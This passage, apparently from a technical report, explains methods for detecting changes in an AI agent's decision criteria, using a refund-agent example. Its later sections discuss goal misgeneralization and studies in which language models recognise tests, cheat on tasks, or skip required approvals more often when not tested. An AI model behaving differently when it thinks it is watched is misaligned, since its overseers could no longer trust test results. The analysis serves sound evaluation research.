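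V = μ − r(μ² + σ²)

where r is the weight on risk. The probability of choosing A over B depends on (κ/temperature) × (V_A − V_B), so κ divided by the temperature plays the part of β. If a provider hides the temperature, the choices can't separate it from κ. They still reveal r, because it is the ratio of two fitted weights and the scale cancels.

All twelve models were averse to risk, with r between about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. Suppose a model chooses between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. With r = 0.003, the values are 4.6 and 7.0, so the riskier investment is preferred. With r = 0.011, they are 3.6 and −1.0, so the safer one is. Given the estimates of κ, the larger of two Qwen 3 models would choose the riskier investment about 80% of the time, and Ministral 3 would choose the safer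 one about 60% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster also tested the method on models whose criteria they knew. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have an r of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated r from questions not used in the training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates differ from the targets by about 4.3 and 3.5 of their own standard errors. These errors are tiny compared with the differences between models, so the method is accurate enough for practical use. The training also raised κ from 0.04 to 1.0 and 0.7, which made the copies far more decisive, and the method distinguished this from the change in r.

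The sample includes two generations of Google's Gemma. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, r halved from 0.008 to 0.004 and κ rose sixfold. These changes may be due to model size rather than the newer version, because the Gemma 2 model has 9 billion parameters and the Gemma 4 model has 31 billion. Two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters differ in r by almost as much (0.009 and 0.005).

Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than both others also shifted the odds between the original two in every model tested. When both investments were identical, many models almost always chose the same letter. In ordinary logs, a software update that adds an action to the refund agent's menu or reorders the actions could therefore look like a change in the agent's weights. Analysts should compare decisions that offered the same options in the same order.

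### Contradictory choices

Fitting a logistic model tests one formula that the analyst has chosen. Revealed preference analysis, a more general method from economics, tests whether any stable criterion could have produced the choices. It suits agents that divide a budget.

Suppose the shop lets an agent spend €9 a week on tea and coffee for the staff:

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | The agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
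|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €2 | €1 | 4 tea, 1 coffee | €9 | €6 |
| Week 2 | €1 | €2 | 1 tea, 4 coffee | €9 | €6 |

In week 1, the agent could have bought 1 tea and 4 coffee and had €3 left for more of either. It chose 4 tea and 1 coffee, so it must prefer the purchase it made. In week 2, it could have bought 4 tea and 1 coffee and had €3 left, but it chose 1 tea and 4 coffee. A utility function gives every purchase a number, with higher numbers for preferred purchases. No utility function that rises with the amount of tea and coffee fits both weeks.

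Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain the general rule in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. An agent reveals a preference for one purchase over another by choosing it when the other cost no more, and a strict preference if the other cost less. The choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, if no chain of these preferences that includes a strict one leads back to its starting purchase. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an increasing utility function fits the choices if and only if they satisfy GARP. The function must be increasing because an agent indifferent between all purchases could have made any choices.

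Afriat's theorem also gives a calculation. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers u_t, for the utility of each purchase, and positive numbers λ_t, for the value of an extra euro in each week, that satisfy

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

for every pair of weeks s and t. Here p_t lists the prices, x_t lists the quantities, and the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up. For the tea and coffee, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

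A linear programming solver can check whether these inequalities have a solution for a long history. Any solution gives a utility function that fits the choices, but never the only one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the theorem to radars that adapt to the aircraft they track, and recommends working with the whole set of utility functions that fit instead of picking one.

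### What consistency proves

A contradiction doesn't prove that the agent's criterion changed between the two weeks. The agent may have made a mistake, or it may treat a high price as a sign of quality. People often violate GARP too. In an experiment that *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses, only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP over 50 budgets, and the other 134 probably hadn't all changed their tastes.

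Researchers therefore also measure how serious the violations are. To calculate the usual index, the analyst assumes the agent had less to spend and finds the largest share of the actual budget at which the contradictions disappear. In the tea example, the index is 6/9 ≈ 0.67, because with less than €6 the agent could not have bought on either occasion what it bought on the other. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that in tests of GPT-3.5 the average index was above 0.997 for decisions about risk, time, sharing and food, higher than for people in comparable experiments. It also cites a study in which assigning a model a persona, such as "economist", substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. A new system prompt could therefore make an agent's choices less consistent.

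Consistent choices don't prove that the criterion is stable either. Suppose the agent cares only about coffee in week 1 and buys 9 packets at €1 each. In week 2 it cares only about tea, which now costs €1, and it buys 9 packets of that. An agent that always wanted as many packets as possible would have made the same purchases, so the choices satisfy GARP despite the change. The test can find a contradiction only if the prices make one possible. The tests of GPT-3.5 used two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which *Revealed Rationality* considers adequate for their purpose but less demanding than what language models make possible.

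Most agents don't face prices, so researchers usually create artificial ones. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), for example, a model divides 100 points between two accounts over 25 rounds with varying exchange rates. The theory is harder to apply to ordinary outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that tests of language models treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the purchase.

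The test also works without prices when an agent chooses from a short list of actions. Each chosen action counts as preferred to every other action on its menu, and the choices fit one strict ranking if these preferences never form a cycle. The software project PrefGraph ran this test on GPT-4o mini, at its least random setting, with five kinds of business decision. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* reports that one ranking explained all the choices in 92% of the set-ups for handling technical alerts, 88% for customer support and 74% for screening job applications.

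One of the contradictions concerned a job candidate with relevant experience but no degree. When the model could either put the application on hold or arrange a phone interview, it chose the interview. When it could also reject the candidate, it chose to put the application on hold. The model was the same, and only the options were different. If the shop gave its refund agent a new option in the autumn, a contradiction between spring and autumn choices might have the same cause.

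### The test of Aprem and Krishnamurthy

A contradiction would be better evidence of change if the choices before some date fitted one utility function and the choices after it fitted a slightly altered one. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, turned this idea into a test. They assume that the agent has a base utility v(x), and that from an unknown date t* every unit of each good i gains a fixed extra value αᵢ:

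utility = v(x) before t*

utility = v(x) + α·x from t* onwards

The data fit this model if there are numbers v_t, positive λ_t and positive αᵢ that satisfy three sets of inequalities:

v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for t before t*

v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) − α·(x_s − x_t) for t from t* onwards

αᵢ ≤ λ_t p_t,ᵢ for every good i and t from t* onwards

The first set of inequalities is Afriat's condition. The second removes the extra value from later choices and requires what remains to fit the base utility. The third caps the extra value of a good at what the agent gives up to buy it, since otherwise the base utility would have to fall as the agent got more of the good. The analyst tries each possible date and looks for one at which all the inequalities have a solution.

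The tea and coffee choices, which no single utility explains, fit this model with a change before week 2. One solution is v₁ = 3, v₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 2 and α = (1, 4), so that coffee gained four times as much value as tea. A change could therefore explain the contradiction, but two weeks of data give no reason to believe that one happened. Many values of α usually fit, and Aprem and Krishnamurthy choose the smallest.

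Because real data contain errors, there may be no date that satisfies every inequality exactly. For each date, the analyst then finds the smallest allowance that would make the inequalities hold, and picks the date with the smallest allowance.

Aprem and Krishnamurthy compared this test with CUSUM in 1,000 simulated histories with two goods. They gave CUSUM the agent's utility functions from before and after the change, so it only had to find the date. They gave the new test neither function, and they judge its performance comparable given that disadvantage. The simulated agents followed the test's own model, in which the change adds a fixed value to each unit, so the simulation can't show how the test performs on other kinds of change.

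They then applied the test to a 2005 Yahoo game in which players traded imaginary shares in competing technologies. They used the number of searches for WiFi and WiMAX, two wireless technologies, as the "prices" and the share prices in the game as the "quantities". The data for 1 to 17 April satisfied GARP, but the data for 1 to 29 April violated it. The model with a change on 18 April fitted the whole period. The smallest extra value was 0 for WiFi and 5.9 for WiMAX.

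This is a weak demonstration. The text attributes the change to Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip, while a figure caption attributes it to a new WiFi product and a peak of interest in WiFi. The researchers looked for an explanation after they had the date, and technology news is so frequent that they could probably have found one for most dates in April. Treating search counts as prices is also questionable. Any noisy history that violates GARP satisfies it up to some date, so the lack of violations before 18 April is unremarkable on its own. A convincing test would apply the method to many histories with known dates of change, and to others with no change.

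The refund agent has no budget to divide, so the logistic model suits it better. The revealed-preference test is more useful for agents that allocate money, advertising or computing time at changing prices.

### Several criteria in one history

All these methods assume that the agent uses one criterion within each period. An agent might instead alternate between several, and a change in how often it uses each would look like a change in its weights.

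Animal behaviour provides a precedent. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (2022), Ashwood and colleagues studied mice that reported which side a visual pattern appeared on. Researchers had usually attributed the animals' errors to random lapses. Ashwood and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model in which the mouse is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own logistic weights, and a table gives the probabilities of switching between them. In one state, the mice relied heavily on the pattern. In the others, they mostly favoured one side whatever they saw. A state typically lasted for tens to hundreds of decisions.

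Suppose the refund agent has a careful state, in which it approves 95% of good requests and 10% of bad ones, and a hasty state, in which it approves 95% of good requests and 90% of bad ones. If it goes from being hasty 10% of the time to 30%, the share of bad requests it approves rises from 18% to 34%. In a signal detection analysis of the totals, d′ would fall from 2.6 to 2.1 and c would move from −0.4 to −0.6, even though the agent's judgment and threshold are unchanged within each state. The order of the decisions would reveal the switching between states, because wrong approvals would come in runs.

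Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the criterion from sequences of choices rather than single ones. It infers a reward function, a score for each situation and action, that would make the observed sequence a sensible plan. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so every method needs further assumptions to select one. Older methods also assume that the reward never changes. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, May 2026) relaxes that assumption.

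PRISM assumes a fixed number of goals, each with its own reward function and therefore its own policy. A small neural network reads the history so far and gives each goal k a weight g_k. PRISM then updates these weights using the action a that the agent takes in situation s:

probability of goal k = g_k·π_k(a|s) / Σⱼ g_j·π_j(a|s)

An agent's history might make the goals "be careful" and "clear the queue" equally likely. If the agent then pays without checking, which has a probability of 10% under the first goal and 60% under the second, the probability that it is clearing the queue rises from 50% to 86%. The method alternates between assigning actions to goals in this way and re-estimating the rewards and the network until the results settle.

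Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM in three settings. One was a simulation in which an agent on a five-by-five grid heads for one corner, but each barrier it meets makes it more likely to give up and go to the opposite corner. PRISM predicted unseen runs better than four other methods, and its estimate of the current goal followed the hidden count of barriers. Sheng and colleagues also claim that PRISM reconstructed both goals most accurately. Their table supports this for giving up, but for the original goal, a method that assumes a single reward had a smaller error (2.06 against PRISM's 2.40).

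The second setting was a maze with 127 locations, which ten thirsty mice explored for seven hours in the dark. With three goals, PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for the best earlier method the researchers tested and 42% for a model with one goal. The researchers could recognise the three goals as seeking water, going home and exploring.

The third used recordings of robot arms under human control. PRISM divided them into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling, although nobody had labelled these phases. It is doubtful that they are separate goals, since a person who wants to move a cup has to do the first three in turn. The number of goals is also uncertain. Predictions kept improving up to six goals, the most the researchers tried, but they reported four because more made the segments too short to interpret.

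None of the three settings involved a language model. PRISM also needs complete recordings and a finite list of situations, so an operator who tried it on refund decisions would first have to sort the requests into such situations, with the usual risk that the sorting hides the change.

The opposite mistake is to infer a new goal from a new policy. An agent that is still learning changes its behaviour constantly while its reward stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that fixed reward from how the agent's policy changes. The method groups neighbouring runs, estimates a policy for each group, and looks for the reward that would have moved each policy towards the next. It worked in small route-planning simulations, but it assumes that the observer knows how the agent learns and how fast.

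### Mixed preferences in language models

Language models may also mix several criteria. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to choose repeatedly between pairs from lists of 50 items. Two tasks were matters of judgment (which joke is funnier and whom a runaway car should hit), and two had correct answers (comparing the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes).

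The choices were often circular. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. For nearly every combination of model and task, a single ranking with random errors could not explain the extent of these contradictions, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

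They then fitted a mixture in which the model draws one of several rankings at random and chooses by it, with some error. For most combinations, the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

A model may produce several rankings without holding several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking of the 50 cities by population placed Denver 41st, and another placed it third, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on the rankings, and that errors affecting several comparisons at once could produce similar patterns. The number of rankings is also uncertain, because two of the estimates were about 4.9, while the method allowed at most five and became less reliable at five in tests on artificial data.

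These results make it harder to compare two periods. If the refund agent sometimes uses a strict ranking and sometimes a lenient one, its approval rate can fall because it uses the strict one more often, even if neither ranking has changed. The rate can also stay the same while both rankings change. Likewise, Chawla and colleagues found that some models had similar overall rankings but different components.

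They also provide the most striking contrast between generations of a model, although they did not set out to track versions. On the car dilemmas, the overall rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B had a correlation of only 0.06, so knowing whom one model would sacrifice is almost no help in predicting whom the other would. Gemma 4 followed a single ranking that protected children and pregnant women, while describing Gemma 3's choices took about two rankings, neither of which was easy to interpret. Here too, the models differed in size and training as well as generation. An operator who replaced one with the other would have good reason to expect different decisions, but couldn't tell from these choices which difference was responsible.

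## What behaviour cannot reveal about the internal procedure

An agent's behaviour can change while its criterion stays the same, for example when damaged goods make up a smaller share of refund requests. Better logs and stratification help analysts avoid mistaking a change in the mix of cases for a new criterion, but they can't reveal a change in the criterion that didn't alter any recorded decision.

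### A switch that leaves no trace

Suppose the shop issues receipts only to customers who have an account, so every refund request comes with both or with neither. In the spring, the agent goes by the receipt. Over the summer, the provider retrains the model, and in the autumn the agent goes by the account:

| Kind of request | Share of the caseload | Approval rate in spring | Approval rate in autumn |
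|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt and account | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Neither | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Receipt only | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Account only | 0% | 20% | 80% |

No statistic computed from the ordinary log can detect this change, because the totals, the order of actions and the approval rate in each stratum are the same in both seasons. In CUSUM, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for every decision, so the statistic stays at zero. A logistic model can estimate only the sum of the two weights, which is about 2.8 in both seasons. The log doesn't determine whether the receipt has all of that weight, half of it or none, and a million more decisions of the same kinds wouldn't help.

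A criterion is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could single it out. Two criteria are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of recorded behaviour. Both properties depend on the data. For example, the spring and autumn criteria are equivalent for this caseload, but a few requests with a receipt and no account would distinguish them.

Suppose such requests start to arrive in January, when the shop begins letting guests buy without an account and emails them receipts. The agent denies 80% of guests' refund requests. A method for finding break dates would date the change to January, months after the criterion changed. An analyst who stratified the requests would find a new kind with no earlier decisions to compare against, and might conclude that the agent had always been strict with guests.

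### Many rewards for one policy

The same problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a sequence of choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Even if we assume that the agent acts optimally, many reward functions fit its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every policy is then equally good.

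Less trivial rewards can fit too. Suppose the refund agent first verifies a customer's identity and then pays:

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | 0 | 5 |
| Pay after verifying | 10 | 5 |
| Stop after verifying, without paying | 0 | −5 |

Under reward B, the agent seems to value verification for its own sake. But verifying and paying earns 10 in total under both rewards, and verifying and stopping earns 0 under both, so the agent should act the same way. Reward B comes from reward A by a rule called potential shaping:

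new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

In this example, Φ is 5 after verification and 0 in every other situation, and γ, the discount on later rewards, is 1. When the agent leaves a situation, it loses whatever it gained by entering it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data:

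| What the analyst observes | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Which actions are best in each situation | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Which of any two courses of action is better | At least the scale of the reward |
| How often a noisy agent prefers one of any two courses of action | Only the reward for steps that can't happen |

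These results assume unlimited data and, for the noisy agents, a SoftMax rule with a known β. Under those assumptions, an inconsistent agent reveals more than a consistent one. If the agent always approves, its score for approval might exceed the alternative's by 1 or by 100. If it approves 73% of the time, the difference must be about 1/β.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for the intended use. According to Skalse and colleagues, this is true for most kinds of data if the use is finding the best policy in the same environment. This can stop being true when the environment changes. Suppose that when the agent denies customers' requests, half of them accept the decision and half appeal. The agent's reward for a denial might be −1 in either case, or it might be 0 if the customer accepts and −2 if the customer appeals. Both average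 −1, so the agent's choices would be the same under either. If the shop then adds an appeal button and 90% of denied customers use it, the average stays at −1 under the first reward but falls to −1.8 under the second, which would make the agent less willing to deny requests.

Larger offsetting rewards would produce larger differences. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the outcome probabilities have changed, the rewards that fit the old data can imply any average. The result requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action. It is also a worst case, since an analyst may have good reasons to rule out extreme rewards.

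### Goals and mistakes

The results so far assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They were writing about people, whose mistakes are systematic, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent by its reward R and its planner p, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, including any errors it makes:

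π = p(R)

The analyst observes only the agent's behaviour, π. Any reward fits π, because some planner would turn that reward into π. If an agent refuses lamp returns on day 33, its reward could be for saving the shop money, or equally for pleasing customers, with a planner that pursues this badly.

In other parts of science, a preference for simple explanations often settles such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they give three explanations that are about as short as a description of the policy alone:

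- The reward is zero, and the planner always produces this policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

The explanation that a sensible person would give, in which the agent has real goals and specific weaknesses, is probably longer than any of these. In another explanation, the agent has the opposite goals and always pursues the opposite of what it wants. The two explanations are nearly the same length, because turning one into the other takes little more than two minus signs.

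The argument isn't fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on program length, and observing the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily remove it. The analyst has to assume something about what the agent is trying to do or what kinds of mistake it makes.

The signal detection analysis of the refund agent assumed that the agent was trying to approve good requests and reject bad ones, so it counted approvals of good requests as successes and approvals of bad ones as errors. An agent that was trying to approve bad requests and usually failed would have produced the same percentages. Few people would believe this of a refund agent, but their doubt would come from knowing how developers train such agents, not from the percentages.

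### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

A test adds another difficulty if the system can notice it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what a test can prove about alignment, meaning whether a system acts as its developers intend. Each alignment hypothesis θ is a full account of how the system would act in any interaction, written as a policy:

π_θ(a | h, z)

Here h is the interaction so far, and z is anything the system can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as an unusually tidy database. The theorem has three assumptions:

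- The test covers only a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses under consideration include ones in which the system's actions depend on z.
- At least two hypotheses agree on every interaction in the test and differ on others.

Therefore, no test of this kind can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the system's replies, averaged over the signs of testing that might be present. Each reply has the same probability under both hypotheses, so each record does too.

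The theorem depends mainly on its third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything a test can record, no result can separate them, whether or not the system notices the test. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and doesn't claim that testing is useless. Signs of testing matter because they make the third assumption more plausible. If the refund agent always treats identical requests identically, the shop can learn about real decisions by using real requests as tests. But an agent that responds to signs of testing may approve a request in the test and deny the same request from a customer.

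In a toy example from the paper, an agent crosses a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. Three kinds of agent pass the test: one that always avoids lava, one that steers by the guardrails and makes mistakes without them, and one that takes risky short cuts when there are few guardrails. Only the third resembles deliberate cheating, but the theorem also covers the second. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to show that a system whose behaviour depends on signs of testing can exist.

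The paper's most useful result for operators is a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in real use can differ:

V ≤ √(2·I)

An agent can behave differently in tests and in real use only to the extent that its surroundings indicate which setting it is in. Suppose a sign identifies the setting correctly 55% of the time. An agent that relies on it completely will act as if in a test during 55% of tests and 45% of real cases, so the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most 10 percentage points. If the sign is right 80% of the time, the difference can reach 60 points. More realistic tests make such signs less reliable, which limits what an agent could hide even if nobody knows its criterion.

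### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning) describes a well-known demonstration that training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous. The researchers trained a small neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that had learned to go to the coin would behave the same way as one that had learned to go right.

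When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Its training record was good, but could not have shown which goal it had learned.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The gap of 3.6 points is too large to be chance over so many levels, but it might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. The agent's success rate therefore doesn't show that it ever aimed for the coin. Recordings showed it running past the coin and then jumping against the right-hand wall.

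The agent might also have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, because the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels in which the player could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which rules it out as the goal. Another part of the agent's network, which estimated how much reward to expect, gave its highest values just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent may not have had a single goal.

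A second game from the same paper resembles the receipts and accounts more closely. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape.

Some variety in training prevented much of the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough. These were small networks in simple games, and the percentages don't measure how often language models learn the wrong goal.

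### Models that recognise tests

Whether Santos-Grueiro's assumption applies to current language models depends on how well they recognise tests and on what they do when they recognise one. Researchers have measured recognition much better than they have measured how models respond to it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They report the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this range corresponds to identifying about 70% to 80% of transcripts correctly. A model that acted on such judgements could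 show a behaviour at rates that differ by roughly 40 to 60 percentage points between tests and real use.

The test transcripts behind those figures contained a larger share of simple chats, so a rule that called every chat a test would already score 0.60. The benchmark also asks the models directly whether a chat is a test, which doesn't show whether they would think of the question while working. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within months.

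The evidence on what models do when they can detect a test is mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming sessions. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

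A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do better on it, and its guess about the test's purpose may explain why. The model succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. It succeeded in only 22.8% of those in which it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warnings for such instructions. The researchers caution that they could match the test runs to real sessions only approximately.

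A small experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an incentive to cheat. Adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison is useful because only the line changed, but it covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The newer model might also have treated the line as a hint to behave well.

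*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding statements about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

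*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong internal signs of test recognition in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Transcripts counted only if the recognition seemed to shape a choice, but cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

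When an operator compares two versions of an agent, a change in how often the agent recognises tests can look like a change in its decision criteria. Suppose both versions of the refund agent skip a required approval 30% of the time in ordinary work and 5% of the time when they recognise a test. The spring version recognises 10% of the test cases and the autumn version recognises 60%. The skip rate measured in testing falls from 27.5% to 15%, and the operator concludes that the agent has become more careful, although it still skips 30% of required approvals in ordinary work.

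### What a clean record supports

Suppose instead that the agent has handled 3,000 cases that required approval and asked for it every time. If its true rate of skipping approval is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the rate p were 0.1%, the chance of a clean record would be about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the shop can put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit after n clean cases is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

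This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out many violations. An agent that handles a million such cases a year could skip approval up to 1,000 times and still be within the limit. The limit is also weaker if the cases aren't independent. If they came from 600 sessions, and the agent only repeated its first answer in each session, the limit would be 0.5%.

The limit applies to the mix of cases in the record and not to each kind of case within it:

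| Kind of case | Number in the record | Highest rate consistent with no violations (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| A kind that makes up 10% | 300 | 1% |
| A kind that makes up 1% | 30 | 9.5% |
| A kind that never occurred | 0 | 100% |

If the agent has never had a request from an impatient manager, a clean record sets no limit on how often it would skip approval for such a request. If all 3,000 cases came from a test the agent could recognise, the record also sets no limit on how often it would skip approval for real requests. Nor can a clean record show that the agent will stay the same after its provider's next update.

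### Whether a hidden difference matters

An operator might reply that the difference between two criteria has no practical importance if both lead to the same action in every case, because customers get the same refunds.

The philosopher Ned Block made the classic argument that the inner process can matter even when behaviour is the same. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whatever the other person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as an intelligent person, but Block held that it would have no intelligence of its own. On his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, which no conversation within the hour could reveal.

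Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. If each of ten lines could be any of 1,000 sensible sentences, it would need 10³⁰ of them. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against the idea that intelligence consists in the capacity to behave in certain ways.

Block's argument doesn't refute the operator, who wants correct refunds and may not care whether the agent is intelligent. If the two criteria agree in every case that will arise, the operator is right. But the record contains only past cases, and future ones may differ. Even Block's machine cannot reply once its stored conversations run out. The agent that switched from receipts to accounts treated every customer as before until guests arrived.

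A refund agent could come to resemble Block's machine on a small scale. If the shop's fixed test cases end up in a model's training data, the next version may memorize the approved answers and pass the test perfectly while deciding new requests by a different criterion. The shop can check for this by writing new requests of the same kind and comparing the agent's results on them with its results on the fixed cases.

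The reason behind a decision can also matter when somebody wants to change the agent. A model with better vision will deny fewer good requests if the agent has been misreading photographs, but it won't help if the agent denies them to save money.

### Narrowing the candidates

An operator can reduce the number of criteria that fit the decision history by adding cases on which those criteria disagree. A few requests are enough to distinguish the receipt criterion from the account criterion. Suppose the shop writes ten different requests with a receipt and no account, and the agent approves eight. An agent that goes by the receipt approves such requests 80% of the time, and one that goes by the account approves 20%. Each approval is four times as probable under the receipt criterion, and each denial is four times as probable under the account criterion. Together, the eight approvals and two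 denials favour the receipt criterion by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096.

The analyst can find missing cases by tabulating each pair of features in the log and looking for combinations that never occur. Twenty features make 190 pairs, which a program can check in seconds. The operator should start with combinations that real customers might soon produce, such as guests with receipts, since hidden differences there are most likely to matter.

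The number of test cases needed depends on how complicated the criterion might be. If ten yes-or-no features each add a fixed weight to the score, eleven well-chosen kinds of request are enough to estimate the ten weights and the constant. If any combination of features might have its own effect, the operator needs all 1,024 kinds. In both cases, the operator also needs enough answers to each kind to average out chance.

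Editing real requests works better than inventing new ones, partly because a request that a customer really wrote is less likely to look like a test. The shop can take a request that the agent has already decided, remove the account, keep everything else the same and compare the answers. If the answer changes more often than it does when the agent gets the same request twice, the account affects the decision. In the log, customers with accounts may differ from others in ways that nobody recorded, so a difference in decisions may not be due to the account.

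Changing the consequences can help too. The two rewards for a denial led to the same choices when half of the customers appealed, but not when 90% did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for a class of noisy agents, observing an agent act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, can resolve the ambiguity. The proof requires the reward to stay the same throughout, which an analyst looking for a change can't assume. The observations in different environments therefore need to be close together in time, so that the agent has little chance to change between them.

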